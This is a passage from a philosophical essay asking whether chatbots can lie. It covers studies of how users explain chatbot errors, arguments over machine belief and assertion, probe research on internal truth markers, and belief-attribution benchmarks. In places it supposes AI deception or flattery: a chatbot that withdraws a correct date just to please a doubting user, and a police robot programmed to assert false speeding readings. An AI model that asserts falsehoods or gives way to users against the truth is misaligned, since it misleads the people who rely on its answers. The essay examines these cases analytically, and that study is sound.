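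In early 2024, interviewers asked 12 of the participants why ChatGPT produces false answers, which is closer to the driver's question. Half found it strange and had no explanation. Three thought ChatGPT seems to aim for an answer that sounds right to any question, whether or not the answer is accurate. Another suggested that it misreads words in the user's request, and another that its training data might be wrong. None of the explanations that Zhan and colleagues report involves a wish to deceive.

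We would call these faults bullshit, misunderstanding and honest error in a person. None of the interviewees argued that ChatGPT "must have known", although several believed that it draws on vast amounts of text from the internet. They might be suspicious of a human expert who had read that much and still invented the names of leading figures in marketing, as ChatGPT did for one of them. They may have excused ChatGPT because they couldn't think of anything it would gain. But 12 people are too few to show how common this reaction is, and all of them were already used to ChatGPT's mistakes.

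Most of them were mainly concerned with when to check ChatGPT's answers. A university lecturer began checking only after she had caught it in a mistake, as truth-default theory would predict. A solicitor said he checked almost every answer in detail, but admitted that on subjects he didn't know he would take what ChatGPT told him "as the truth". In the larger survey, 54% of people kept using ChatGPT as before after a deceptive response, 39% used it less and 7% stopped.

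### When a chatbot simply gets something wrong

In *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues showed 162 people conversations in which a chatbot makes a mistake, with no mention of what the chatbot thinks or wants. In one, it recommends a research article that does not exist. In another, it gives the wrong time for a reservation. In the third, it suggests nursing or teaching to a woman, Alice, who has said only that she likes solving problems and working in teams. The chatbot then apologises, and participants chose between different apologies.

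Ashktorab and colleagues also asked participants how they would react to each mistake and sorted their explanations into categories. After the invented article, 20% said their trust would depend on how the chatbot did in future, another 20% accepted that chatbots have limitations, and 18% said they would distrust it. After the wrong reservation time, 12% thought the user might have caused the problem, for example by giving unclear information. After the suggestion about nursing, 12% blamed the chatbot's programming and 9% blamed its training data. None of the categories is about lying or intent to deceive, although an invented reference with authors, a journal and page numbers would look like fraud if a student handed it in.

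When asked directly, most participants took a mechanical view of chatbots. On average, they rated how far chatbots have things like intentions, beliefs, desires and consciousness at 2.4 out of 7. Ashktorab and colleagues call this moderate, but it is closer to the bottom of the scale than to the middle. One participant wrote that chatbots "just spit out info in a mostly random pattern". The average rating for how much control and responsibility chatbots have over what they do was almost as low, at 2.5.

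Yet some of the same people criticized the chatbot's apologies as they might criticize a person's. One type of apology explained the cause of the mistake, such as biases in the training data. Of the reasons participants gave for rejecting this type, 12% were that it made excuses or shifted the blame. A few people thought the more emotional apologies were insincere or faked. As in Banks's study, people seem to deny that a chatbot has a mind but react to its words as though it had one. But people who call a machine's apology insincere may mean only that there is no feeling behind it, which is what a mechanical view implies.

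The study doesn't settle whether people infer motives from a chatbot's mistakes. Participants weren't asked whether the chatbot lied, and the categories record only what they mentioned. Apologies that blamed the training data may also have suggested that explanation to them. The study had no human comparison, so we can't tell how many participants would have suspected a librarian who recommended the same non-existent article.

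None of these studies gave one group a false answer from a chatbot and another group the same answer from a person, and asked both to choose between a lie, a mistake, carelessness and a technical fault. Kneer's results suggest that the two groups would answer alike if they believed that the speaker knew the truth. The interviews and the reactions to the invented article suggest that people seldom assume a chatbot knows the truth, or don't think it matters whether it does. Varying who runs the chatbot would also be useful. If the driver learned that his answer about the bridge came from an app belonging to the café on the far bank, he might well suspect a lie, but he would probably blame the café for it rather than the app.

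## Can a language model believe or understand what it says?

Most people will say that a robot in a story lied if the story describes what the robot thinks, but most doubt that chatbots think anything when researchers ask them directly. Surveys can't show which answer is right. The answer matters because a speaker must have beliefs to be honestly mistaken, deluded or lying.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot when the Golden Gate Bridge opened, and it answers "1936". The user asks whether it is sure, and it apologises and gives the correct year, 1937. If a person did this, we would say that they thought it was 1936, or misspoke, and then corrected themselves. Philosophers disagree about whether either description is true of the chatbot, largely because they disagree about what it takes to have a belief.

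### The room and the octopus

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined sitting in a locked room with a stock of Chinese characters and a rulebook in English. People outside pass him questions in Chinese. He finds the same shapes in the rulebook and passes back whatever shapes it prescribes. The people outside take him for a native speaker, but he understands no Chinese. His argument runs:

1. A computer running a program manipulates symbols purely by their shape.
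2. Searle does the same in the room, and he doesn't understand Chinese.
3. So running a program is not enough for understanding, however good the answers are.

The best-known reply is that Searle is only one part of a system, and that the whole system, including the rulebook and the characters, might understand Chinese even though he does not, just as a brain understands things that no single neuron does. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook, and so become the whole system, and still not understand Chinese. His critics respond that his head might then contain a second speaker whose thoughts he couldn't access. Nobody can check this, so the argument depends on whether one finds the idea of a second speaker absurd.

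Cappelen and Dever (2025) reply differently in *Going Whole Hog*, a book-length defence of the view that ChatGPT has a mind. They say Searle's story shows at most that something could answer well without understanding, so good answers are evidence of understanding but, like most evidence, fallible. If we find Jones standing over a corpse with a knife, the bare possibility that he is innocent doesn't make us less sure that he is the killer. But that confidence rests on experience of how people come to be in such situations, and we have no comparable record of how often fluent machines understand what they say.

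The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller published a related argument in 2020, aimed at language models. In their story, two English speakers on separate islands exchange messages through an underwater cable, and a very clever octopus listens in. It has never seen anything on land, but it studies the patterns in the messages until it can predict what one speaker would reply to the other. They argue that it still doesn't know what the words mean:

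1. The meaning of a word such as "coconut" links it to something outside language.
2. A language model learns only from form, that is, from sequences of words.
3. Nobody can learn those links from form alone.
4. So a language model doesn't learn what words mean.

Cappelen and Dever answer with externalism, a theory of meaning associated with the philosopher Saul Kripke. On this view, a speaker can refer to something she has never seen and couldn't pick out, because a chain of other speakers connects her word to it. People who have never been to China can talk about the Tianzi mountains. Someone who is wrong about everything the logician Kurt Gödel did still refers to him when she uses his name. The people who wrote a network's training text had seen coconuts and bridges, so the network's words "coconut" and "bridge" might refer to those things through the same kind of chain.

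This is a good reply to the view that speakers must be able to point to what they mean, but it may not show that the network's words refer to anything. On Kripke's account, a speaker who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person she got it from. A network without intentions can't meet this condition, and whether networks have intentions is part of the dispute.

Newer models have also weakened the octopus argument. Lin (2026) points out in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that developers increasingly train models on other material as well as text. The second premise therefore no longer covers all models. In Bender and Koller's story, the octopus fails when an islander meets a bear and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks. Chatbots can now give sensible answers to questions like that, so text seems to carry more information about bears and sticks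 than the story suggests. Bender and Koller could still say that the answer has a meaning only for the islander who reads it, but then they could no longer treat the octopus's failure as evidence for their view.

### Predicting the next word

Murray Shanahan, one of the authors of the role-play account of chatbots, warned in "Talking About Large Language Models" (2022) against using words such as "knows" and "believes" too freely. When we ask a model who first walked on the Moon, he argued, we are really asking which words are likely to come next in text of this kind. His case against belief goes roughly as follows:

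1. A bare language model only predicts likely sequences of words.
2. To have beliefs about our world, a system must be able to update them appropriately in the light of evidence from that world.
3. Predicting sequences of words does not provide this ability.
4. So a bare language model has no beliefs about our world.

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) think arguments like this confuse what a system's training rewards with how the system does it. Natural selection rewards organisms for leaving descendants, and people keep track of many truths as a by-product. Similarly, a network might predict text about bridges better if it kept track of when they opened. So the fact that a model is trained only to predict words doesn't settle whether it has beliefs. The comparison doesn't show that networks do track the truth, and Herrmann and Levinstein accept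 that networks may turn out to have no beliefs.

Cappelen and Dever challenge the demand for updating, first by pointing out that many dogmatic people ignore evidence but still have beliefs. This misses Shanahan's point, because he asks for an *ability* to update, and even a dogmatist stops believing that it is dry outside when he gets wet. For their stronger reply, they told ChatGPT that a bag held 999 large red marbles and one small blue one, and that they had picked a marble at random. It was 99.9% confident that the marble was red. When they added that the marble was small, its confidence dropped to zero. ChatGPT received this information only as text, but people also learn most of what they know about distant places from what others tell them, and we still count that as evidence.

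Shanahan limited his claim to simple systems built on a bare model. Lin distinguishes the training objective from what the finished product can do, since a product may let the model search databases or run programs and use the results in its next prediction. A chatbot that looks up the Golden Gate Bridge before answering is using evidence from our world, at least indirectly.

But conversations don't change the network's adjustable numbers, so the chatbot's correction to 1937 will be gone when the next user asks, unless the product stores notes. A man who lost every correction overnight would have a serious memory disorder, but we would still say he believed the corrected date until he went to bed. So the forgetting is a reason to doubt that the chatbot has lasting beliefs, but it doesn't rule out short-lived ones.

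### Borrowed meaning

Another of Searle's arguments concerns where a model's meanings come from. He compares three statements. "I am thirsty" reports a real mental state. "My lawn is thirsty" is a figure of speech. A French sentence that means "I am very thirsty" does have a meaning, but only because people use it that way. Searle calls the aboutness of a real mental state intrinsic, and that of the sentence derived. Critics of machine belief can argue:

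1. Beliefs have intrinsic intentionality.
2. A language model's states are about things only because people gave the words their meanings.
3. So a language model's states are not beliefs.

The philosopher Emma Borg accepts that a model's output is meaningful but denies that the model has any intentionality of its own, so she doubts that it understands or thinks.

Cappelen and Dever reply that much human thought borrows its meaning too. When Alex thinks that quarks come in three colours, her thought is about quarks because she learnt the word "quark" from other people. Even her visual experience may get its content from natural selection, which shaped her eyes and brain to represent certain things. If borrowed content ruled out belief, most of what we think we believe would not count as belief.

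This seems right about content, but Alex also takes the thought to be true, draws conclusions from it and may drop it if a physicist corrects her. A road sign does none of this with its words. A machine could borrow all its content and still have beliefs if it used that content as Alex does. So it is more useful to ask what a model does with a statement such as "The bridge opened in 1937" than where its content came from.

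### Finding a believer in the behaviour

Dennett's intentional stance offers one way to answer this question. He distinguished three ways of predicting what a system will do: from its physics, from what its designers built it to do, and from the beliefs and goals it ought to have (the intentional stance). It is much easier to predict a chess computer's next move by assuming that it wants to win and has noticed the threat to its queen than by calculating voltages. For Dennett, a system really has beliefs if the intentional stance predicts its behaviour reliably and in enough detail.

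A chatbot seems to be a good candidate for having beliefs. If a user assumes that it knows when the Golden Gate Bridge opened and that it wants to be helpful, she can predict its answers to many questions she has never asked, such as how old the bridge was in 1987. But predicting answers this way fails in places where it would work with a person. The chatbot may give a different date when she regenerates the answer, and its supposed beliefs would give her no reason to expect that.

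Donald Davidson asked how anyone could interpret a speaker whose language nobody else knew. He concluded that an interpreter must start by assuming the speaker is mostly right about obvious matters, such as whether it is raining. Otherwise she couldn't match his sentences to the world, and she could never tell whether he was wrong or she had misunderstood him. His beliefs must also largely fit together, since a "belief" that fit with nothing else he believed wouldn't be a belief. Philosophers call this the principle of charity.

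Chatbots do well on the first half of Davidson's standard because they get most simple facts right. They do less well on coherence, as the regenerated answer shows. Davidson also thought that a thinker must have dealt with objects in a world it shares with others, and the octopus example raises the same issue.

David Lewis proposed a different version of charity, which fits chatbots rather well. He thought we should attribute to a speaker the errors we would have made with the same evidence and training. If a chatbot was trained on text written before a bridge closed, "The bridge is open" is the error we would expect.

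An interpreter also has to say what the system wants, because beliefs predict behaviour only in combination with desires. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman take this interpretationist approach to language models in "What Does ChatGPT Want?". The obvious candidates include a desire to give helpful answers and a desire to please the user. Either would explain most of what a chatbot writes, so an interpreter has to look for cases where they would lead to different behaviour. If a chatbot gives the right date but withdraws it as soon as the user sounds doubtful, a desire to please is the better explanation.

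In "Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?", Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein argue that language models have inner representations by the standards of several leading theories. But they think beliefs and desires require stable dispositions to act, and they find the evidence that language models have such dispositions inconclusive.

### From one answer to a whole mind

Cappelen and Dever go much further. They regard it as plain observation that ChatGPT understands and answers the question when somebody asks it for the capital of France. They infer other mental states from this, since anything that reliably answers questions about a topic knows things about it, and anything that knows something also believes it. They also argue that answering is an action, that actions involve intentions, and that intentions involve goals. They conclude that ChatGPT is a full agent that can believe, want, plan and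 assert things.

They offer these connections as good evidence, not as definitions, so they don't claim that having a mind is just a matter of behaving in the right way. They also deny that odd mistakes are evidence against having a mind. Children make things up and give irrelevant answers, but nobody concludes that they have no thoughts. So the chatbot's "1936" would be no reason to say it has no beliefs.

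Their argument depends heavily on the observation it starts from. They defend that observation by saying that people correctly judge what has a mind well over 99% of the time. Almost nobody thinks that a refrigerator has beliefs. Some people may have believed that ELIZA, an early chatbot with canned replies, had a mind, but only briefly.

But until recently, everything that could hold a long conversation was a person. A detector that responded only to fluent conversation would have had the same excellent record, and it would now respond to chatbots too. Cappelen and Dever consider a similar worry, that we may only be good at recognising people. They reply that we readily attribute minds to fictional creatures that look nothing like us. This is weak evidence that we can recognise other kinds of minds, because a fictional creature has whatever mind its author gives it, so readers can hardly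 be wrong about it.

Users' judgments are also less unanimous than the argument requires. Most participants in the study of chatbot apologies took a mechanical view of chatbots when asked directly. Cappelen and Dever can discount such answers because they count only the judgments people make with their mind-detecting abilities, not conclusions drawn from a theory about computers. But some participants may have based their view on long experience using chatbots.

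One can also accept the observation and reject the connections. Lin separates competence at tasks from agency, and warns against treating fluency as evidence of beliefs or desires. Cappelen and Dever would reply that we use exams to find out what students know, and that it is special pleading to treat right answers differently when they come from a machine. The comparison is partly fair, but an examiner who has met many students knows roughly what else a student can do if she answers correctly. He would have to test a chatbot for those other abilities separately.

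### One wrong date, three theories of belief

An interpretationist would try to decide whether the chatbot believed that the bridge opened in 1936 by asking it more questions. She might start new conversations and ask how old the bridge was in 1987, or whether it opened before San Francisco's Bay Bridge, which did open in 1936. There are several possible results:

- If nearly all the answers fit 1937, the best explanation is that it believed 1937 all along and "1936" was a slip.
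- If the answers fit 1936 until somebody questions them, it was mistaken and changed its mind.
- If it changes any date when a user asks whether it is sure, even a correct one, it probably had no settled belief about the date and was giving way to the user.

A representationalist would look for a state inside the network that represents the date and helps to produce the answer. Suppose that, just before the last digit, the network gave "7" a probability of 0.6 and "6" a probability of 0.3 (invented figures), and the software happened to draw "6". If those probabilities came from an inner state that represented the right year, the network had the correct belief and the error came from the random draw. But the network might instead contain two competing states, one for each bridge, and the user's question might have made the right one dominant. Or it might have only a tendency to continue certain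 sentences in certain ways, with no separate state that represents the date. Then a representationalist would say there was no belief, even if the network had answered all the interpretationist's questions well.

The two may also be about different believers, since the questions test the Assistant and the search for an inner state looks for one in the network.

If belief requires consciousness, a system that isn't conscious never believed either date, whatever its inner state and however good its answers. But people are not conscious of most of their beliefs at any given moment. A sleeping engineer, for example, still believes that the bridge is in California. A defender of the view could require only that a believer be capable of conscious thought, as the engineer is, but then somebody has to establish whether a chatbot is capable of it too. Cappelen and Dever leave consciousness out of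 their book, partly because they think researchers can study belief and reasoning in animals without settling whether the animals are conscious.

So the same conversation could show a slip, a change of mind or no belief at all. Asking the model further questions can help an interpretationist decide between explanations, and studying its network can help a representationalist. Neither method will settle the question for someone who thinks belief requires consciousness, unless there is also an agreed theory of which systems are conscious.

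### Looking for beliefs inside the network

Herrmann and Levinstein recommend looking inside the network because the usual ways of finding out what someone believes work badly on language models. An economist can measure a person's confidence by offering her a bet, but a model can't collect the winnings and may not care about money. In 2024, they also thought that models produced too little behaviour to reveal stable beliefs, though products that let models take actions have since given researchers more to observe. However, researchers can read and change every number in a network, which nobody can do with a brain.

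They want to find an internal marker of truth, a state that tags a statement as true or false and that the network uses in working out what to write. The usual tool is a probe, a small separate program that receives some of the network's internal numbers for a statement but never sees the words. The simplest kind computes

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

where $h$ is the list of internal numbers, $w$ and $b$ are numbers that the researchers adjust, and $\sigma$ is a function that squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. A value near 1 is supposed to mean that the model takes the statement to be true. Researchers usually train the probe on statements whose truth they already know.

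A probe that works well might still have found something other than a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria for deciding whether an inner state is belief-like:

- **Accuracy.** The readings should mostly be correct on settled matters that the model ought to have learnt. True beliefs are supposed to help explain why the model performs so well, and a state that was usually wrong could not do that.
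- **Coherence.** The readings should fit together. For example, $p(\text{not } A)$ should be close to $1 - p(A)$, and "the cup is to the right of the dog" should get about the same value as "the dog is to the left of the cup".
- **Uniformity.** The same way of reading the state should work for different subjects, such as the locations of cities and the sizes of numbers.
- **Use.** The state should help to determine what the model writes.

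Each criterion is a matter of degree, and the better a state meets them overall, the more sense it makes to call it a belief. The first two criteria closely resemble Davidson's demands on a speaker, but they apply to a pattern of numbers instead of a person's words.

An early failure shows that a probe can be accurate without detecting truth. In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes that distinguished true from false statements very well. Levinstein and Herrmann noticed that the statements included no negations, such as "Paris is not the capital of France". On one set of common facts, adding negated sentences reduced accuracy from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, about what guessing would give. The probes did badly even after some training on other negated sentences. They had evidently learnt to detect something that usually went with truth in the original sentences.

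Coherence isn't enough either. Collin Burns and colleagues built a probe without using labels for which statements were true, relying mainly on the requirement that the probabilities of a statement and its negation add to 1. Levinstein and Herrmann found that this method was also fragile. Many properties besides truth meet the requirement. Being believed by most Westerners meets it at least roughly, because most Westerners who believe a statement reject its negation.

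Later work has been more successful. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark responded to these failures by looking for representations of truth that still work when statements are negated or combined. In 2024 Lennart Bürger, Fred Hamprecht and Boaz Nadler proposed an explanation for the trouble with negation, based on two patterns they found in several models' internal numbers. One pattern separates true statements from false ones whether or not they contain a "not", but the other reverses when a statement is negated. A probe trained only on sentences without negation can pick up a mixture of the two and so fail on negated sentences. These results are better evidence for a general marker of truth than the early probes provided. But researchers can test such a marker only on settled facts, where truth is hard to separate from what most reliable sources say.

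Cappelen and Dever doubt that such methods can reveal what a model thinks. When researchers find an internal pattern that responds to pictures of dogs' snouts, they call it a snout detector, but the numbers don't establish that it represents snouts. Cappelen and Dever also think that a system could reason without containing a recognisable state for each step. The criterion of use partly answers the first objection. If changing the supposed marker of truth makes a model treat a true statement as false in everything it writes afterwards, the marker is more than a label given by researchers. A representationalist should therefore give more weight to experiments that change the state than to a probe's accuracy.

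### Does a model know what its user believes?

To lie, a speaker needs beliefs about the world and some idea of what the listener believes. In November 2025, Mirac Suzgun, James Zou and colleagues published a test of whether language models can distinguish what people believe from what is true. They asked 24 models, including versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama and DeepSeek, more than 13,000 questions.

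Some of the questions have the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The right answer is yes even if X is false, but the models often answered no. Desmarais reports in *AI chatbots fail to grasp that people might believe false information* that the researchers told Claude 3.5 they believed the Chinese government had lent dragons to zoos. When they asked whether they believed this, Claude replied that dragons are mythical and that the researchers clearly did not believe it.

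The average scores below for factual questions come from Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), and those for questions about beliefs come from IEEE Spectrum's *AI's Wrong Answers Are Bad. Its Wrong Reasoning Is Worse*. "Newer" models are GPT-4o, released in May 2024, and anything later.

| What the model had to do | Newer models | Older models |
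|---|---|---|
| Confirm that a true statement is true | 91.1% | 84.8% |
| Recognise that a false statement is false | 91.5% | 71.5% |
| Recognise somebody else's false belief ("Mary believes…") | 95% | 79% |
| Recognise the user's own false belief ("I believe…") | 62% | 52% |

In Stanford's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025), Zou says that models lack a complete or consistent mental model of the person they are talking to. He may be right, but the newer models recognised Mary's false beliefs nearly every time, so they can evidently understand that someone believes a falsehood. They struggle when that person is the user. Perhaps post-training teaches them to correct users' mistakes, and they do it even when nobody asks.

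Nguyen and Salim (2026) provide evidence for an explanation of this kind in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*. They gave the question about the user's own beliefs to ten openly available models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, using 18 expressions in place of "I believe". On average, models were 28 percentage points more accurate with true claims than with false ones after "I believe", 49 points after "I am certain" and 50 points after "I vaguely remember". After "I seriously doubt", they were 14 points less accurate with true claims. A model that checks the claim instead of answering the question will tend to go wrong here when the claim is true, because it will deny that the user doubts it.

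In a sample of the reasoning that the models wrote out before answering, 43% mainly checked whether the claim was true. When the claim was false, models that did this answered correctly only 25% of the time, compared with 76% for the rest. To test whether the checking caused the errors, Nguyen and Salim added an instruction that required, allowed or forbade it:

| Expression (false claims only) | No instruction | Checking required | Checking allowed | Checking forbidden |
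|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believe, think, suppose, am certain | 48% | 37% | 57% | 81% |
| Vaguely remember | 33% | 25% | 39% | 62% |
| Am 80% confident | 57% | 36% | 59% | 82% |
| Seriously doubt | 69% | 61% | 72% | 81% |

Nguyen and Salim conclude that the models can recognise users' false beliefs but confuse two tasks. The results fit this explanation well. However, the right answer to all these questions was yes, so an instruction that only made models more likely to say yes would also have raised the scores. Questions such as "I believe X. Do I *not* believe X?", which Nguyen and Salim suggest for future work, would help to rule this out.

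Another experiment, which did check for a bias towards yes, changed the models' internal processing to reduce how much each model drew on the words of the claim while answering. In Llama 3.1 8B, this raised accuracy on users' false beliefs from 59% to 71%, while accuracy at recognising the same kind of claims as false fell only from 83% to 80%. That is good evidence that the claim itself was distracting this model, but the other nine models showed little or no consistent improvement.

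Neither study shows whether the models have beliefs of their own. Three-year-olds usually fail tests of whether they understand other people's false beliefs, but nobody concludes that they have no beliefs. For an interpretationist, the models' confusion about the task slightly strengthens the case that they have beliefs. When a model denies that a user believes what she has just said she believes, its answer makes sense if it took her to be asking whether the claim was true. The principle of charity favours that reading over one that makes the model incoherent.

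Nguyen and Salim did not test the leading commercial models. Some newer ones have been tested on FANToM, a different test that Hyunwoo Kim and colleagues published in 2023. In a typical FANToM conversation, someone leaves, the others reveal some information, and the person comes back. The model has to work out who knows what. A post on the forum LessWrong, *frontier models still lag behind humans at robust belief*, describes a rerun with a fifth of the original material. On the strictest score, which requires a model to answer every question about a scenario correctly, GPT-4 scored 12.3 out of 100 in 2023, and people scored 87.5 on the original test. In the rerun, GPT-5.5 scored 67.4, and Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro all scored above 60.

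The gap between models and people is somewhat uncertain, because another language model graded the answers and some of the official answers are doubtful. In one conversation, Collin greets Nina as if she were Elena, who had heard him describe a family tradition before leaving. According to the official answer, Collin believes Nina doesn't know about the tradition. The model answered that he believes she does know, which is reasonable if he has mistaken her for Elena.

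Models also did much better when they had to choose between two accounts of what somebody believed than when they had to list everyone who knew something. People scored about the same on both, as we would expect if they answered both from a single picture of who knows what. The models either lack such a picture or don't always use it. A speaker would need one to plan a lie for a group of listeners.

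## Does a chatbot assert anything, and if so, who is speaking?

Most definitions of lying require an assertion, a statement put forward as true. An actor who says "I have poisoned the king" on stage knows the sentence is false, but he isn't lying, because he isn't asserting it. If a chatbot doesn't assert its sentences either, it can't lie, however well its network represents the truth. But when a driver asks a chatbot about the bridge, the answer looks very much like a claim. If the chatbot didn't make that claim, perhaps the company behind it did.

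### What an assertion requires

The woman at the filling station clearly asserted that the bridge was open, but philosophers disagree about what made her words an assertion. On one account, she presented herself as believing them. Liars do this without believing what they say, so the speaker doesn't need to hold the belief, but she does seem to need to be capable of belief. Paul Grice's version adds that she must intend the driver to believe that the bridge is open, to recognise that intention, and to believe her partly because he recognises it.

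On another account, she committed herself to the truth of what she said. If the bridge is closed, the driver can fairly accuse her of a mistake, or of something worse if she had no grounds for her claim. He can also expect her to defend the claim or take it back. So on this account, only a speaker who can take responsibility for a claim can assert it.

A third group of philosophers define assertion by a norm, such as the rule that people should assert only what they know. A speaker who breaks the rule still makes an assertion, as long as the rule applies to her. *Chatting with Bots* (Williams and Bayne, 2024) quotes Peter Pagin's comparison with chess, which nobody can play unless its rules are in force. Philosophers then have to explain what makes the rule apply to a particular speaker. She may have to understand it, accept it, or be someone others can penalise for breaking it.

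An assertion presents the speaker as believing something, so some sentences are absurd to assert even though they could be true. One is "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is," which has the same form as an example G. E. Moore gave in 1942. Both halves can be true, because it can rain without the speaker believing it. But anyone who asserts the first half presents herself as believing that it is raining, and then denies that she does.

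Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, used such sentences to test whether language models understand what asserting something requires of a speaker. They gave 12 models 200 of these sentences, spoken by a fictional character called Robin, and asked whether what she said made sense. Nearly all the models accepted the sentences less often than ordinary ones but more often than plain contradictions, as people do. In another version, Robin was reading the first half aloud from a school worksheet and adding her own comment. This raised acceptance by an average of 53 percentage points when the models reasoned before answering and 40 when they didn't, compared with 6 and 15 points for ordinary sentences. So most of the models could distinguish asserting a sentence from reading it out.

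The models were less consistent about the speaker's state of mind. Zheng and colleagues asked each model what a speaker called Robin could say in various situations, and separately what situation she could be in if she said a given sentence. When Robin's evidence showed that it was raining but she believed it wasn't, the models answered that she could assert only that it was not raining. But when given Moore's sentence, they answered that a speaker in that same situation could have said it. In their written reasoning, they often recalled the paradox as a known rule, and some models named Moore in more than 89% of cases.

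Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the paradox as a fact about sentences rather than a requirement on speakers, which fits the mismatch well. But the models were judging Robin's sentences, not making their own claims. Small children make claims long before they could pass such a test, so the experiment is better evidence about how well the models understand assertion than about whether they can assert things.

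### Can anyone hold a chatbot to its word?

Williams and Bayne give three reasons for taking chatbot assertion seriously. Developers train chatbots to be informative, so providing true sentences is arguably part of what they are for. Chatbots also switch between uses of language, and we object to an invented fact in an answer but not in a short story. Finally, chatbots usually defend what they have written, give reasons for it, and withdraw it when someone shows that it is wrong, as we expect asserters to do.

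Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, accept part of this. They argue that an asserter must produce outputs whose function is to describe the world, and that the people it deals with must be able to sanction it. A network that has only learned to predict text fails the first requirement. Networks trained further for correctness may meet it, but they still fail the second.

A sanction here is mainly a loss of credibility. As Williams and Bayne explain the argument, it involves three conditions:

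1. Listeners keep track of how credible the speaker is.
2. The speaker is sensitive to this.
3. Losing credibility is bad for the speaker.

Users can keep track of a chatbot's reliability, and post-training arguably makes some chatbots sensitive to people's assessments of their reliability. Butlin and Viebahn's objection concerns the third condition. They imagine a thermometer with a button that people press when a reading is wrong. After enough presses, the thermometer cleans and recalibrates itself. It responds to its reputation, in a sense, but nobody would say that it makes assertions or that pressing the button punishes it. They suggest that a system would probably have to be conscious or care about something to have something to lose, and they see little reason to think that current chatbots are conscious or care about anything.

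One might object that a dying man who no longer cares what anyone thinks of him can still tell a lie. Butlin and Viebahn could reply that he is the kind of speaker whom others can normally sanction, even if they can't do much to him now. Their thermometer example is persuasive, but perhaps only because a thermometer lacks so much else, such as the ability to explain its reading or take it back. A chatbot that could do all this without caring about its reputation would be a harder case, and current chatbots roughly fit that description.

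Williams and Bayne conclude that chatbots are "proto-asserters". A toddler who answers "zoo!" when asked what she did today is doing something like asserting, but she only partly understands her words, her listener and the rules. Williams and Bayne think that chatbots also partly meet many of the conditions for assertion, though not the same ones as toddlers. This description is sensible, but it leaves open whether a chatbot can lie. We don't usually call a toddler a liar until we are fairly sure that she knows the truth and wants us to believe something else. Whether a chatbot's false sentence is anything like a lie would depend on the same two things, however close the sentence is to a full assertion.

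Other philosophers set stricter conditions for assertion. Sparrow et al. (2025) argue in *The Testimony Gap* that to assert something, a speaker must be able to answer morally for doing so. Schlangen (2025) presents two arguments from the premise that only persons can assert. One concludes that language models don't assert because they aren't persons, and the other that they are persons because they do assert. Since both arguments share the premise, choosing between them requires an independent reason to think that models assert or that they aren't persons.

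### Speaking for somebody else

Perhaps a chatbot only delivers an assertion that somebody else makes. Nickel (2013) proposed an early version of this idea in *Artificial Speech and Its Authors*. In his example, a father sends his eight-year-old daughter to the shop for flour, and when she asks for it there, she is delivering his request.

Green and Michel (2022), in *What Might Machines Mean?*, develop the idea with two imaginary police systems. Traffic I is a set of cameras that automatically sends speeding drivers a letter demanding a fine of 50 euros. It conveys information in words on the town's behalf, but Green and Michel doubt that it asserts anything itself, because it has no inner representations of how things are or should be. RobotCop, a mobile police robot, has such representations, and it tracks traffic, questions drivers and decides whether to fine or warn them. Green and Michel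 argue that the best explanation of its behavior would attribute beliefs and objectives to it. It could then perform real speech acts for the police department, as long as what it said fell within the department's commitments. It wouldn't need consciousness or Grice's nested intentions to do so, any more than a tax clerk needs them to send a standard demand.

They even describe how RobotCop could lie. Its designers could program it to tell a driver who disputes a speeding charge that its radar measured him at 10 km/h over the limit, whether or not it believed this. By their definition, a speaker lies by asserting something it doesn't believe, with or without an aim to deceive. But a police department is not normally committed to false accusations, so it isn't obvious that it would be committed to these statements. If the department ordered them, it would be lying through the robot. If a rogue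 engineer added them, the engineer seems more like the liar than the robot or the department does.

Green and Michel claim only that such machines are technologically possible. The proxy view is harder to apply to a general-purpose chatbot because, as Williams and Bayne point out, nobody stands behind it as the father stands behind his daughter. They also borrow a dilemma from Butlin and Viebahn. Someone who reads out another person's script only conveys that person's claims. A spokesman who chooses his own words is himself making claims about what his employer thinks, so he must meet all the requirements for asserting something. A chatbot that composes its own answers resembles the spokesman, so calling it a proxy leaves open whether it can assert anything.

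The view works better when an organisation uses a chatbot to speak about its own affairs. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot on the airline's website had wrongly told a grieving passenger that he could claim a reduced fare after his trip. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this because the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. The tribunal did not need to decide whether the chatbot had asserted anything.

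The user is sometimes the speaker. If the woman at the filling station gets a chatbot to draft a notice saying the bridge is open, reads it and pins it to the door, she is making the claim, and if she knows the bridge is closed, she is lying. But the driver who asks a chatbot for information can't be asserting the answer, because he is the person it is meant to inform.

Löhr (2025), in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, argues that proxies can't close the gap in responsibility that chatbots create. When a person claims something, the listener is entitled to demand a justification from that person. Löhr thinks responsibility for a chatbot's words seems to belong to the chatbot, so either chatbots don't really speak or we must broaden our idea of responsibility. A less drastic possibility is that a company can owe compensation for a sentence nobody asserted, as it can for a faulty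 brake.

### Make-believe and role play

Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, thinks no one is speaking. He argues that on most theories of meaning a chatbot's output is literally meaningless, because no one produced it with an intention to communicate. On his account, users treat it as meaningful because they are playing a game of make-believe, in which the output is a prop and the chatbot is a fictional character. The output can be a prop even though no one intended it as one, just as a banana can serve as Brutus's dagger even though the farmer who grew it never intended that.

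Mallory's main example is ELIZA, a chatbot that Joseph Weizenbaum built in the 1960s and set up as a therapist. His secretary had watched him write the program, but after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. He took this as a sign of delusional thinking. Mallory points out that if the secretary had really believed in an artificial person, she might have worried about switching it off at night. More probably, she was absorbed in a fiction and wanted some privacy.

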